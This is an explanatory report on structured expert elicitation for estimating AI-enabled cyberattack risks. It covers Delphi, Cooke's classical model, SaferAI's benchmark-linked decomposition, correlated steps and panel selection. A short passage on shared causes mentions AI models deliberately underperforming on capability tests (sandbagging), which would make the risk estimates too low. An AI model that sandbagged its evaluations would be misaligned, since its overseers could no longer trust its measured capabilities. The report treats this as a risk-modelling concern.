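# Structured expert judgment for quantifying AI risks without data

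## What structured expert judgment is and where it came from

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for obtaining probabilities from experts when the data normally used to estimate them do not exist, and for checking how far to trust those probabilities. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies use it. TU Delft's *Introduction to expert judgment*, a chapter of lecture notes for engineers, gives extreme water levels in the Port of Rotterdam in 2050 as a typical case, because planners must prepare for them now but cannot measure them yet.

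AI risk presents the same problem. Suppose a risk assessor has to state the probability that, in the coming year, attackers with the help of an AI system will shut down a regional electricity grid for more than a day, and nobody has ever done it. The count of past cases is zero, which is little help. An event that happens once a year on average still has about a 5% chance of not happening in three years, so three years without an attack hardly rule out even that rate. The AI systems of those years also differ from the ones attackers will have next year. If the assessor declines to give a number, whoever relies on the assessment will tacitly supply one. The assessor can instead ask people who know about grids, attackers and AI systems what they believe.

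Asking experts is a second-best option. In *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, guidance on nuclear waste disposal for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) describe elicitation, the procedure that turns an expert's uncertainty into stated probabilities, as formal, highly structured and well documented. They also insist that expert judgment only brings together what experts already know, much of it conflicting, and creates no new knowledge. The NRC's staff had criticised the Department of Energy for planning to rely on elicitation in place of measurements and analysis, and the guidance rules out that substitution wherever data are reasonably obtainable.

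### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability of 3% for an attack that has never happened is a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of belief, because there are no past attacks from which to calculate a frequency. An analyst can measure it through the person's choices. The analyst offers an expert a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the attack happens within the year, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, three of them red. Her probability for the attack is below 3% if she prefers the urn and above 3% if she prefers to bet on the attack. The analyst then changes the number of red balls until she has no preference, at which point the share of red balls equals her probability.

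The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out this approach in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it axioms in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a probability that those preferences fix uniquely. Real people sometimes violate the axioms. In the Ellsberg paradox, for example, people prefer a bet at known even odds to a bet whose odds they do not know. Roger Cooke, the Delft risk analyst whose work dominates the later history of the field, suspects that much of the effect is fear of manipulation by an experimenter who knows the odds (interview with Nane and Hanea, 2021, in *Building on Foundations*). He would like to see this tested in an experiment where neither side knows them.

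Cooke himself points to a limit that matters more for risk assessment, which is that Savage's axioms require only consistency. Any subjective probability, paired with any utility, counts as rational in Savage's sense, so an expert who puts the probability of the grid attack at 0.1% and a colleague who puts it at 40% both meet this standard. To decide which of them to trust, an assessor has to look at the reasons they give or at their record on questions whose answers can be checked.

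Experts may face two kinds of uncertainty at once. Kotra and colleagues describe engineers who drill a few boreholes to learn how easily water passes through a layer of rock. The rock's permeability varies from place to place, and more drilling would not change that. Risk analysts call this variation in the world aleatory uncertainty. The engineers also do not know what structures the boreholes missed, and those could change the effective permeability of the whole layer. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more drilling would reduce it.

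Some attempts at the grid attack would succeed and others would fail even if every attacker had the same AI system and the same skill. This variation is different from lack of knowledge, which here means that nobody knows whether the success rate is nearer 1% or 30%. An expert asked only "how uncertain are you about success?" may answer about either. The analyst can separate the two by asking what share of such attempts would succeed and how sure the expert is of that share.

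### Quantiles, calibration and information

Experts usually answer a question of this kind with quantiles, which are values that they think the true answer has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose the expert gives 1%, 6% and 30% as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the success rate. She thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is below 1%, an even chance that it is above or below 6%, and a one-in-twenty chance that it is above 30%. The range from 1% to 30% is her 90% interval.

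The success rate is a target question, meaning one whose answer the risk estimate depends on but nobody knows. Nobody may ever know it, so the expert's interval cannot be marked right or wrong. Analysts who want to check her judgment therefore also ask her seed questions, or calibration questions. These come from her own field, and the analyst knows the true answers, or will soon, but she does not. For a grid security specialist, a seed question might ask for the median time utilities took last year to repair a certain class of fault, if a regulator has the figure but has not yet published it.

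Suppose she gives 90% intervals for 20 seed questions and only ten contain the true value. If each interval had an independent 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance of missing ten or more would be about seven in a million, so bad luck is a poor explanation. She is overconfident, meaning her intervals are too narrow. If her interval for grid attacks is also too narrow, the true value is much more likely to exceed 30% than she thought, and an estimate that relies on her answer may leave out the outcomes the assessor most needs to know about.

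Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An expert with poor calibration could reduce her misses by widening every interval until it excluded almost nothing, but then her answers would be useless. Analysts therefore assess informativeness as well as calibration. Cooke's information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution.

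### From Delphi to the classical model

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that did much of its work for the US Air Force, developed one of the earliest formal procedures, the Delphi method. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates it to 1953, when he and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with controlled feedback to RAND's earlier work on pooling opinions. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the experts were economists. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the experiment ten years later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and wrote that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could offer.

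The Delphi method was designed to avoid the problems of committee discussion. Dalkey argued that when a group meets face to face, the person who talks most sways it, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. He also argued that much of the talk serves the members' own interests and that members bend towards the majority. Delphi replaces the meeting with anonymous questionnaires, feeds the panel's answers back between rounds, and takes a statistical summary such as the median as the group's answer.

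Dalkey gave a simple argument for using the median of the experts' estimates. If the truth lies above the median, every estimate below the median is further off than the median, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below it. So the median is at least as close to the truth as half the panel, and an assessor who cannot tell the better experts from the worse does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random. Dalkey called this a very weak statement. If the assessor has some way to tell the experts apart, the argument no longer settles whether to use the median.

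He then tested the procedure in ten experiments at RAND in 1968. Fourteen groups of students from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, discussion made the group's estimates worse and anonymous feedback made them better. But students answering general-knowledge questions are a weak stand-in for specialists judging their own subject. By then, companies and public bodies were already using Delphi for long-range forecasts. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) described a new attitude toward the future among planners and researchers in the 1960s that was replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis as a basis for planning. RAND also published the most hostile review, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated,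 and that other questionnaire techniques should replace it except for informal use. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that the early studies that did compare Delphi predictions with reality had very uneven results. He is the author of a rival method, but a panel can indeed converge over several rounds and still be wrong.

In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study, or Rasmussen report, which was the first to apply probabilistic risk assessment to core meltdowns, at two commercial reactors. Such an assessment breaks an accident into a chain of failures and combines their probabilities. Where operating records gave no probability for a failure, the team turned to experts. Cooke credits the team with publishing the experts' raw answers, which let readers see how widely the experts disagreed, but he finds the way it chose its final distributions from those answers "rather inscrutable". *Use of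 expert judgment in NUREG--1150* recounts that a review committee under Lewis criticised the study in 1978 and that the study lacked a comprehensive uncertainty analysis. General practice was slow to improve. When the consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick reviewed uses of expert opinion for the NRC, it found that most relied on the experts' common sense, with little help from specialists in eliciting probabilities.

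NUREG-1150, the NRC's assessment of severe accident risk at five US plants, tried to use expert judgment properly. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on its methodology, says experts were consulted because some of the phenomena were too rare or too severe to settle by experiment or observation. The experts were asked about specific issues. According to the NRC's record of one panel, these included how much hydrogen a boiling water reactor would produce inside its vessel during an accident, and whether the bottom of the vessel would fail.

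*Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes what is evidently this study. In the first round of elicitation, the project team questioned mostly in-house experts and its own staff, and peer reviewers strongly criticised it. For the second round, the team trained its experts in making probability judgments, helped them break hard questions into parts, interviewed them one at a time and documented the results. About 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions, about 25 each. Reviewers liked this round much better, which shows that the process had become easier to defend. But nobody had scored the experts, so it is unclear whether the numbers had become more accurate.

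There was also no settled way to combine experts' answers. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used expert panels to estimate earthquake hazard at reactor sites in the eastern United States. Kotra and colleagues report that the two teams reached significantly different results from essentially the same data, and that a later review found the differences generally came from how each team had combined its experts' answers.

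Cooke's classical model responds to both gaps. French (2021), in *The Classical Model*, traces it to a project that the Dutch government funded at Delft University of Technology from 1985 to 1989, where it developed alongside two competing methods. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date it to publications of 1987, 1988 and 1991, the last of them Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Its central idea is to treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis. The analyst supposes that the expert's stated probabilities are correct, calculates how surprising the true answers to the seed questions would then be, and gives more weight to experts for whom the answers are less surprising and who are also informative.

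Cooke called the result "rational consensus", a phrase he took from Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who proposed in 1981 that experts weight one another until the group reaches an equilibrium. He thought their scheme unscientific and impractical, since busy experts will not travel long distances to grade each other. In his version, the experts agree in advance to accept the outcome of the scoring as the group's answer, though each may privately believe something else. The standing objection is that experts who do well on the seed questions may not do well on the target questions. This objection is a serious one for AI, where good seed questions are hard to find.

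### Surveys, tournaments and single guesses

An opinion survey measures what a population believes. It relies on having many respondents, each of whom typically spends a few minutes on a question and gives no reasons. Cooke's panels have about ten experts, who may assess up to 100 quantities in interviews that he now says must not exceed four hours. Ten people are too few to represent a profession, but the panel is meant to draw out what they know and their reasons.

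Forecasting tournaments are a closer relative. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, forecasters gave probabilities for current events, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The organisers dropped the weaker forecasters in stages until they had a small group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy. Cooke counts this as a form of performance weighting, but argues that it takes too much time and too many participants to be practical for science and engineering problems. A tournament also needs questions whose answers become known, and the success rate of an attack that nobody has tried may never be known. Seed questions provide some of a tournament's rigour without requiring an answer to the target question.

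Even if a single expert's guess is excellent, the assessor has no way to know that, and no second opinion to show how far equally qualified people disagree. Kotra and colleagues allowed informal judgment in licence applications but asked that its rationale be adequate, transparent and documented. They also warned that even a well-run elicitation does not oblige anyone to accept its conclusions.

An elicited probability can be defensible and still turn out to be wrong. It is defensible when outsiders can inspect how the analyst got it, from the wording of the questions to the arithmetic used to combine the experts' answers, and when the analyst has tested the experts and the method wherever possible.

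## Turning a risk into questions that experts can answer

Experts can only give useful probabilities if they are all answering the same question. Suppose an analyst asks a panel, "How likely is it that AI will cause a major attack on the power grid?" One expert may picture a two-hour blackout in a single town in the next decade, while another pictures a week-long national blackout next year. If the first says 60% and the second says 1%, they may still agree on how likely each event is.

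A target question is well defined if two people with full information about what happened would agree on the answer. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. A question can pass only if the analyst specifies the event, the time span, the population (which attackers and which grids) and the conditions the expert should take as given. The question above specifies none of these.

The hardest part to repair is "AI will cause". Investigators may never find out whether the attackers used a language model. Even someone who had read everything the attackers typed into it could argue about whether the attack would have failed without it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. The analyst does better to take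 AI out of the event and put it in the conditions:

> Suppose that throughout 2027 criminal groups have unrestricted access to an AI model that reliably solves a named hacking task but fails at harder ones, and that grid operators' defences stay as they were on 1 January. What is the probability that, during 2027, at least one break-in by such a group into a US grid operator's computers leaves 100,000 or more customers without power for over 24 consecutive hours?

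The analyst then repeats the question, but asks the experts to suppose that the groups have no useful AI. An expert who answers 2% to the first version and 0.5% to the second thinks AI would make such an attack four times as likely. This increase is called uplift, a term that also covers increases in how often attackers strike and how much damage they do. Nobody can check the expert's estimate of uplift directly, because at most one of the two suppositions can come true.

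### SaferAI's six steps

Few experts know enough about hackers, AI models and power grids to answer such a question well in one go. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, developed at the French non-profit SaferAI, for splitting a risk into smaller questions. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

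**Choosing scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team graded attackers on a RAND scale that runs from OC1 (hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Its initial categories allowed 560 combinations. It dropped the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that have been common and that AI seemed likely to help with. The nine scenarios it chose include phishing by hobbyists, ransomware against small firms, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states.

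This way of choosing favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI worm that spreads through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for one year but less so for five. Some participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current methods produce only a lower bound on total risk because they omit so many scenarios.

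**Splitting each scenario into parameters.** The team calculates the expected damage from a scenario as a product of four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to roughly $500 million. The defences needed depend on which factor rises, since AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

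The probability of success is usually the most complex factor, so the team splits it further using MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its machines and stealing data. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. If the attacker must succeed at every step, the team multiplies the probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the routes' chances of success. Chances of 30% and 20% therefore give 44%. Sometimes the attacker can try only one route, as when a thief who has an insider smuggle data out on a USB stick cannot then risk also sending it over the network.

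**Estimating the baseline.** The team next estimates every parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. It relies on incident statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI, and a cybersecurity specialist reviews each set of estimates. To test the review, the team gave one specialist a scenario with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. One was the chance that ransomware attackers manage to run their code on a small firm's machines, which the team raised from 50% to 85%. The specialist objected to all three and suggested 60% for that one. But the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and it tested only one reviewer, so this is weak evidence that reviewers normally catch such errors.

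Baselines will also get harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues observe that attackers are building AI into their work in ways that outsiders cannot see, so analysts will be able to confidently count fewer and fewer attacks as unaided.

**Choosing capability indicators.** An expert who estimates the effect of AI needs to know how capable the AI is. The team described capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. It looked at about two dozen and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The best AI models at the time still failed many tasks in both, and the team could rank the tasks by difficulty. It ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken. Many attacks begin by tricking people, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can do this.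 For those steps, the experts had to guess a model's skill at deception from its skill at hacking.

The team then asks experts the method's central question: if this is the hardest benchmark task that the model can solve, what is the value of the parameter? An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group is to succeed in writing a certain type of malware, given full access to a model that can solve a particular coding task but nothing harder. "Can solve" means that the model succeeds at this task and at easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at harder ones. The team encourages experts to consider the skills that the task requires and also what else such a model could probably do.

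Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the team interpolates between their answers to get a curve that links benchmark performance to, for example, the chance of getting into a network. The main advantage of this question form is that an analyst can run the benchmark on a new AI model and read the risk estimate off the curve without reconvening the panel. This is possible because the experts judge a level of capability instead of a named product.

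But a real AI model may solve a task near the top of such a ladder and fail one near the bottom, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the cyber report, and the analyst then has to decide where on the curve it belongs. Two experts may also look at the same puzzle and draw very different conclusions about what a model that solves it could do for a criminal. If so, they are again answering different questions, even though the wording is precise.

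The method also takes experts a lot of work. The ransomware scenario for small firms had ten parameters at five levels each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates, each with an uncertainty range and reasons. They then had to revise these estimates after a discussion that followed the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi. To limit the work, the team skips any step that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI can add little there.

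Finally, the team combines the answers in a computer simulation. The team fits a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range for each parameter. The computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of annual damage for the scenario.

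This distribution shows how unsure the panel is about average annual damage, which is easy to confuse with how much damage varies from year to year. It shows the former because the team asks experts how unsure they are about averages, such as the average success rate across all attempts. Suppose everyone knows that a $20 billion attack happens in one year out of 20 and that nothing happens in the other 19. There is then no uncertainty about the average, which is $1 billion a year, but there is still a 5% chance of losing $20 billion next year.

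Murray and colleagues say the method can support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but without further modelling it can support them only for average annual damage. A regulator who cares about disasters probably wants to know about individual years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method is likely to underestimate risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

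### How finely to divide a risk

The analyst has to decide when to stop splitting the risk into smaller steps. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller steps make estimates more accurate, because an expert who estimates a broad parameter has to weigh many considerations at once. Smaller steps also show where attackers most often fail, and so where extra defensive effort might help. They are easier to match to benchmarks that test narrow skills, too.

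However, experts may picture different attacks. One expert may imagine an attacker getting into a company's network with a stolen password, while another imagines the attacker using a flaw in the company's software. An intruder with a valid password looks like an employee and may be harder to detect later. If the analyst multiplies the second expert's estimate for getting in by the first expert's estimate for staying hidden, the result describes an attack that neither had in mind. A single expert can make the same mistake by imagining a password at one step and a software flaw at the next.

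Splitting can also leave out routes the analyst did not think of. An expert who estimates the overall chance of getting in can allow for these, at least intuitively. Suppose attackers have three independent ways in, each with a 10% chance of working, and the analyst lists only two. The model then gives 19% when the true figure is 27%. Modellers can add a "leak" term to allow for unlisted routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, which biases its estimates downwards wherever it missed a route.

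The team's rule is to keep splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one, but to stop if choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes. This typically happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out. For state attackers, whose methods are often secret, the team mostly stays with broad tactics. The rule is sensible, but the modeller must judge which error is larger. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that such poor data justify more detail, and worried that it would give a false sense of accuracy.

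One critic went further and argued in an online exchange with SaferAI that the team should skip the steps. Instead, it should describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them directly for the median annual damage. The experts would then know far more about the model than they could learn from a benchmark score. They could also allow for reactions that SaferAI's product of four factors leaves out, such as more people launching attacks if these become very profitable, or companies spending more on defence if losses mount. The critic was happy for experts to explain their reasoning with rough models of their own, but expected their overall judgment to be more accurate than the product.

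SaferAI's team replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. It also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved people's estimates, though it admitted that these were old and might not apply to its models. The team argued that an expert who estimates total damage has to build the whole model in her head, and that each expert may build a different one. The team also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a single total cannot show. But it conceded that it did not know whether easier questions still lead to a better estimate once the answers are multiplied together.

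The team had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions, and I agree.

If experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modeller combined the steps, and the narrow questions do not reveal that disagreement.

The split estimate is easier to defend, because an outsider can find the step they dispute. Whether it is also more accurate is an open question, and the team agreed that a comparison would be worthwhile. An analyst can meanwhile ask the same panel for both a direct estimate of the total and estimates for each step, preferably the total first so that the product of the steps does not influence it. If the direct estimate is $1 billion and the product is $100 million, either the model lacks something the experts have in mind or the experts have not thought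 through what their answers imply. The analyst can then ask them which explanation is right.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has four steps, and attackers succeed at each with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that nobody knows how useful a new AI model will be to hackers. If it is not very useful, they succeed at each step with probability 0.1, and if it is very useful, with probability 0.5. The two cases are equally likely, so the average for each step is still 0.3. But the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.0001 in the first case and 0.0625 in the second, which gives an average of 0.031. This is almost four times the earlier answer, although the estimate for each step is the same. Nearly all of the risk comes from the case in which the AI model helps hackers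 at every step.

An analyst can avoid this error by asking about each step on the assumption that the attackers have already passed the earlier ones. Success at the first step is evidence that the AI model is useful, so an expert who reasons correctly will raise her estimate at each step, from 0.30 to about 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50. Multiplying these gives 0.031 again. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume success only at the previous step, which is enough as long as nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. But if an expert doesn't adjust her estimates and answers 0.3 four times, the product falls back to 0.0081.

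Two other features of SaferAI's method help. Each question fixes the AI model's capability, which removes some of the shared uncertainty, and each simulation run takes all its values from the same expert. If one expert answers 0.1 for every step and another answers 0.5, this gives an average of 0.031, whereas picking an expert afresh for each step would give 0.0081. But SaferAI still treats the parameters within one expert's answers as independent. An expert who is unsure whether the model will be useful is unsure about every step for the same reason, and the simulation leaves out that connection.

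The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year if 1% of attempts succeed and 5,000 if 5% succeed, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected number of successful attacks is 130 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 90. A model that assumes independence will instead overestimate the damage if a wave of attacks leads companies to improve their defences, because the success rate then falls as attempts rise.

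Modeling every correlation between parameters explicitly is difficult. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But asking experts for 45 correlations on top of 50 estimates would burden them heavily, and bad estimates of the correlations could do more harm than leaving them out. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters, which is another reason not to split a risk too finely.

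A remedy that takes less work is to identify a cause that several steps share, such as the attacker's skill, and add it to the risk model as a separate parameter. The most important shared cause may be the benchmark score. Testers may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Every estimate that relies on the score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this happening would matter more than any other parameter if modellers included it.

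## Choosing the panel and collecting its estimates

Analysts usually find experts by peer nomination. They ask a few well-known people in the field to name others, then invite those who are named repeatedly. The members' reputations tend to make the panel credible to outsiders, but they are a weak guide to who gives accurate estimates.

For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts' ratings of themselves and each other predict accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology. After briefly describing their backgrounds, participants privately rated how well each person, including themselves, would answer factual questions from their field. They agreed closely about who the experts were, with a correlation of 0.85 between self-ratings and the average rating from others. But the ratings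 did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any of the workshops.

Better-regarded experts may still be slightly more accurate. Nine of the twelve correlations between status and accuracy (one before and one after discussion in each workshop) were in that direction, and the workshops were small enough to miss a weak link. In a group of 20, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would be significant. But the link is too weak to justify relying on the most eminent person available. In most workshops, the group's average after discussion was at least as accurate as the first estimates of its best-regarded member.

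In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found much the same when 76 people predicted measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and nobody had nominated the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. The participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men's 80% intervals typically contained the truth 61% of the time and the women's 81%, partly because the women gave wider intervals. Hemming and colleagues did not know how many women work in the field, so they could not tell whether the nominations were biased.

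An analyst can still use nominations to start a list of candidates, as long as people who were not nominated can also join. Hemming and colleagues advertised at a conference and asked participants to name people who might have useful insight but would not usually be considered experts. They would admit anyone who knows enough to understand the questions. However, most of their participants had a scientific background, so their results do not show that lay people would do as well.

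### Breadth, size and conflicts of interest

Burgman (2026), in *Risk and expert judgment*, advises analysts to vary a panel's age, gender, background and cognitive style. The statistical reason is that averaging reduces only the errors that experts do not share. Suppose each expert's estimate typically misses by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of nine estimates typically misses by about 3.3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they have all read the same reports, the average of nine misses by about 7.5 points, and the average of a thousand by about 7.1.

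After the first few experts, adding a different kind of expert is more useful than adding another of the same kind. A panel on attacks on the power grid might include people who have responded to break-ins at utilities, people who test AI models for hacking skills, researchers who study criminal groups, and someone who doubts that AI helps attackers much.

The panel does not need to be large. Hemming and colleagues found that randomly formed groups of five to nine people did as well as a single group of all 58 people who finished the study. They recommend recruiting 10 to 12, since about a quarter of their participants dropped out. A larger panel, such as the 272 experts in one Delphi study on AI, can show how opinion differs between professions, but its average is not necessarily more accurate.

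Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid on a panel about AI risks. The people who know most about a model's abilities often work for the company that sells it, which benefits from low risk estimates. A consultant who sells protection against AI-assisted attacks benefits from high ones. Excluding both would leave a panel that knows less. Kotra and colleagues wanted experts who were willing to disclose potential conflicts for the record. The analyst can also limit how many experts come from any one employer, and recalculate the result without the experts who have a conflict. The analyst should tell readers if this changes the estimate substantially, for example from 6% to 2%.

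Few people know both AI and the relevant risk well. Murray and colleagues needed experts with a "rare combination of expertise" for up to a month of part-time work on a single risk model. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that the OECD struggled to recruit experts even for a survey about AI alone, which asked whether AI could answer school science questions. The OECD contacted 170 experienced computer scientists, of whom 44 replied to the first email and 18 completed the survey. Paying experts helped. More than half of those offered €800 took part, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. Industry experts were often uncomfortable taking part because they were bound by business secrecy.

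If nobody suitable knows both fields, the analyst can put AI specialists and security specialists on the same panel and let each group explain what it knows to the other. This requires discussion, so a method in which the experts never talk is a poor fit. Baret and colleagues saw the same need within computer science, where specialists in language models might not know of recent advances in computer vision.

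### Specialists or superforecasters

Specialists know things about their field that general forecasting skill cannot replace. For example, someone who has investigated break-ins at utilities may know which alarms operators tend to ignore. Superforecasters have shown that they can turn mixed evidence into accurate probabilities, a skill specialists may never have had to practise.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect superforecasters to make more accurate predictions and specialists to be better at identifying early warning signs. They think specialists tend to predict too many events that fit their own theories and are slow to notice events that don't fit. They give even odds that mixed teams would outperform teams of only one kind. These are informed guesses, and Tetlock is known partly for his work on superforecasters.

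Superforecasters' record may also be less relevant to rare disasters than it seems. They earned it largely on questions that resolved fairly soon, and the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an attack a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect, although the first forecaster thought the risk was ten times as high. Karger and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters much more heavily for giving a near-zero probability to an event that then happens. They also want forecasters to practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

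SaferAI asks specialists for the estimates and has superforecasters question their reasons during the discussion. This division of labour is sensible because a specialist can explain how an attack would work and a superforecaster is used to asking how often such things happen. If both groups give estimates, the analyst should also report each group's estimates separately, because averaging would hide any systematic gap between them.

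### Getting a distribution from one person

Most experts have never had to express their knowledge as a probability distribution, and their first attempts are usually too narrow. When Russo and Schoemaker (1992) asked professionals in advertising, oil and money management for 90% and 95% intervals, typically only 40% to 60% of the intervals contained the true value.

The analyst therefore begins with training. Experts might give 90% intervals for ten practice questions and then count how many of the intervals contain the true answer. Seeing how often they are wrong is meant to reduce their overconfidence, but it is unclear how well the lesson carries over to new subjects. Karger and colleagues, who favour training, note that a century of research has found it hard to transfer skills even between subjects that differ only superficially. For a panel on cyberattacks, practice questions about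 computer security are therefore probably better than general trivia.

Next, each expert receives an evidence pack. Murray and colleagues included base rates (how often similar events have happened), incident reports and comparable historical cases in theirs. The pack is meant to counter availability bias, the tendency to judge events as more likely if examples come easily to mind. An expert who has just read about a spectacular hack might otherwise overestimate how often hacks succeed.

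But an evidence pack can cause another bias, anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have seen. Hemming and colleagues included past data only when these were public and necessary to clarify a question. A shared pack also makes experts' errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging their estimates. For AI risks, where experts may not know even basic incident statistics, the pack's benefits probably outweigh these drawbacks. The analyst can limit the drawbacks by including sources that disagree.

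The expert then answers the questions, usually in one of two formats. Cooke's panels typically give three quantiles: the 5%, 50% and 95% points. These have exact meanings, so the analyst can score them and fit a distribution to them. The alternative is the four-step question, which asks in plainer language for:

1. the lowest value that is realistic
2. the highest value that is realistic
3. the expert's best guess
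4. how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

The first two steps, which set the limits, come before the best guess to prevent anchoring. An expert who starts with "6%" may set her limits close to it, whereas starting with the limits makes her think separately about why the value might be very low or very high. In the last step, she says how sure she is of the limits she chose, so she doesn't have to find limits that fit a preset percentage. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% intervals were too narrow but their 70% intervals were about right, so always asking for 90% intervals may contribute to overconfidence.

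*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step question in three studies with 79 experts in public health and ecology. On average, 68% of the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth, so they were still overconfident, but less so than experts in previous studies. Two of the three studies also compared the format with a three-step version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be very small. The benefit may not come from asking for the limits first, because in later experiments people who gave their best guess last were generally no more accurate or better calibrated than people who gave it first.

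Experts who choose their own confidence levels give intervals that are hard to compare, so the analyst rescales them. Suppose an expert thinks 2% of attacks might succeed at the lowest and 14% at the highest, with a best guess of 6%, and is 70% confident in this range. To turn it into a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70, or about 1.29:

- lower limit: 6 − (6 − 2) × 90/70 = 0.9%
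- upper limit: 6 + (14 − 6) × 90/70 = 16.3%

If the lower limit falls below zero, the analyst sets it to zero. The expert then sees the new interval and can change it if it does not match what she believes.

This simple rule assumes that probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess. If the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve on each side, the right multiplier is about 1.59, and the upper limit becomes 18.7%. Hemming and colleagues used the simple rule, with 80% intervals, mainly so that participants could compare their answers on a graph, and they found that other methods made little difference to the graphs or the discussion. The choice of method could make a difference in a risk assessment, where the highest values may matter most.

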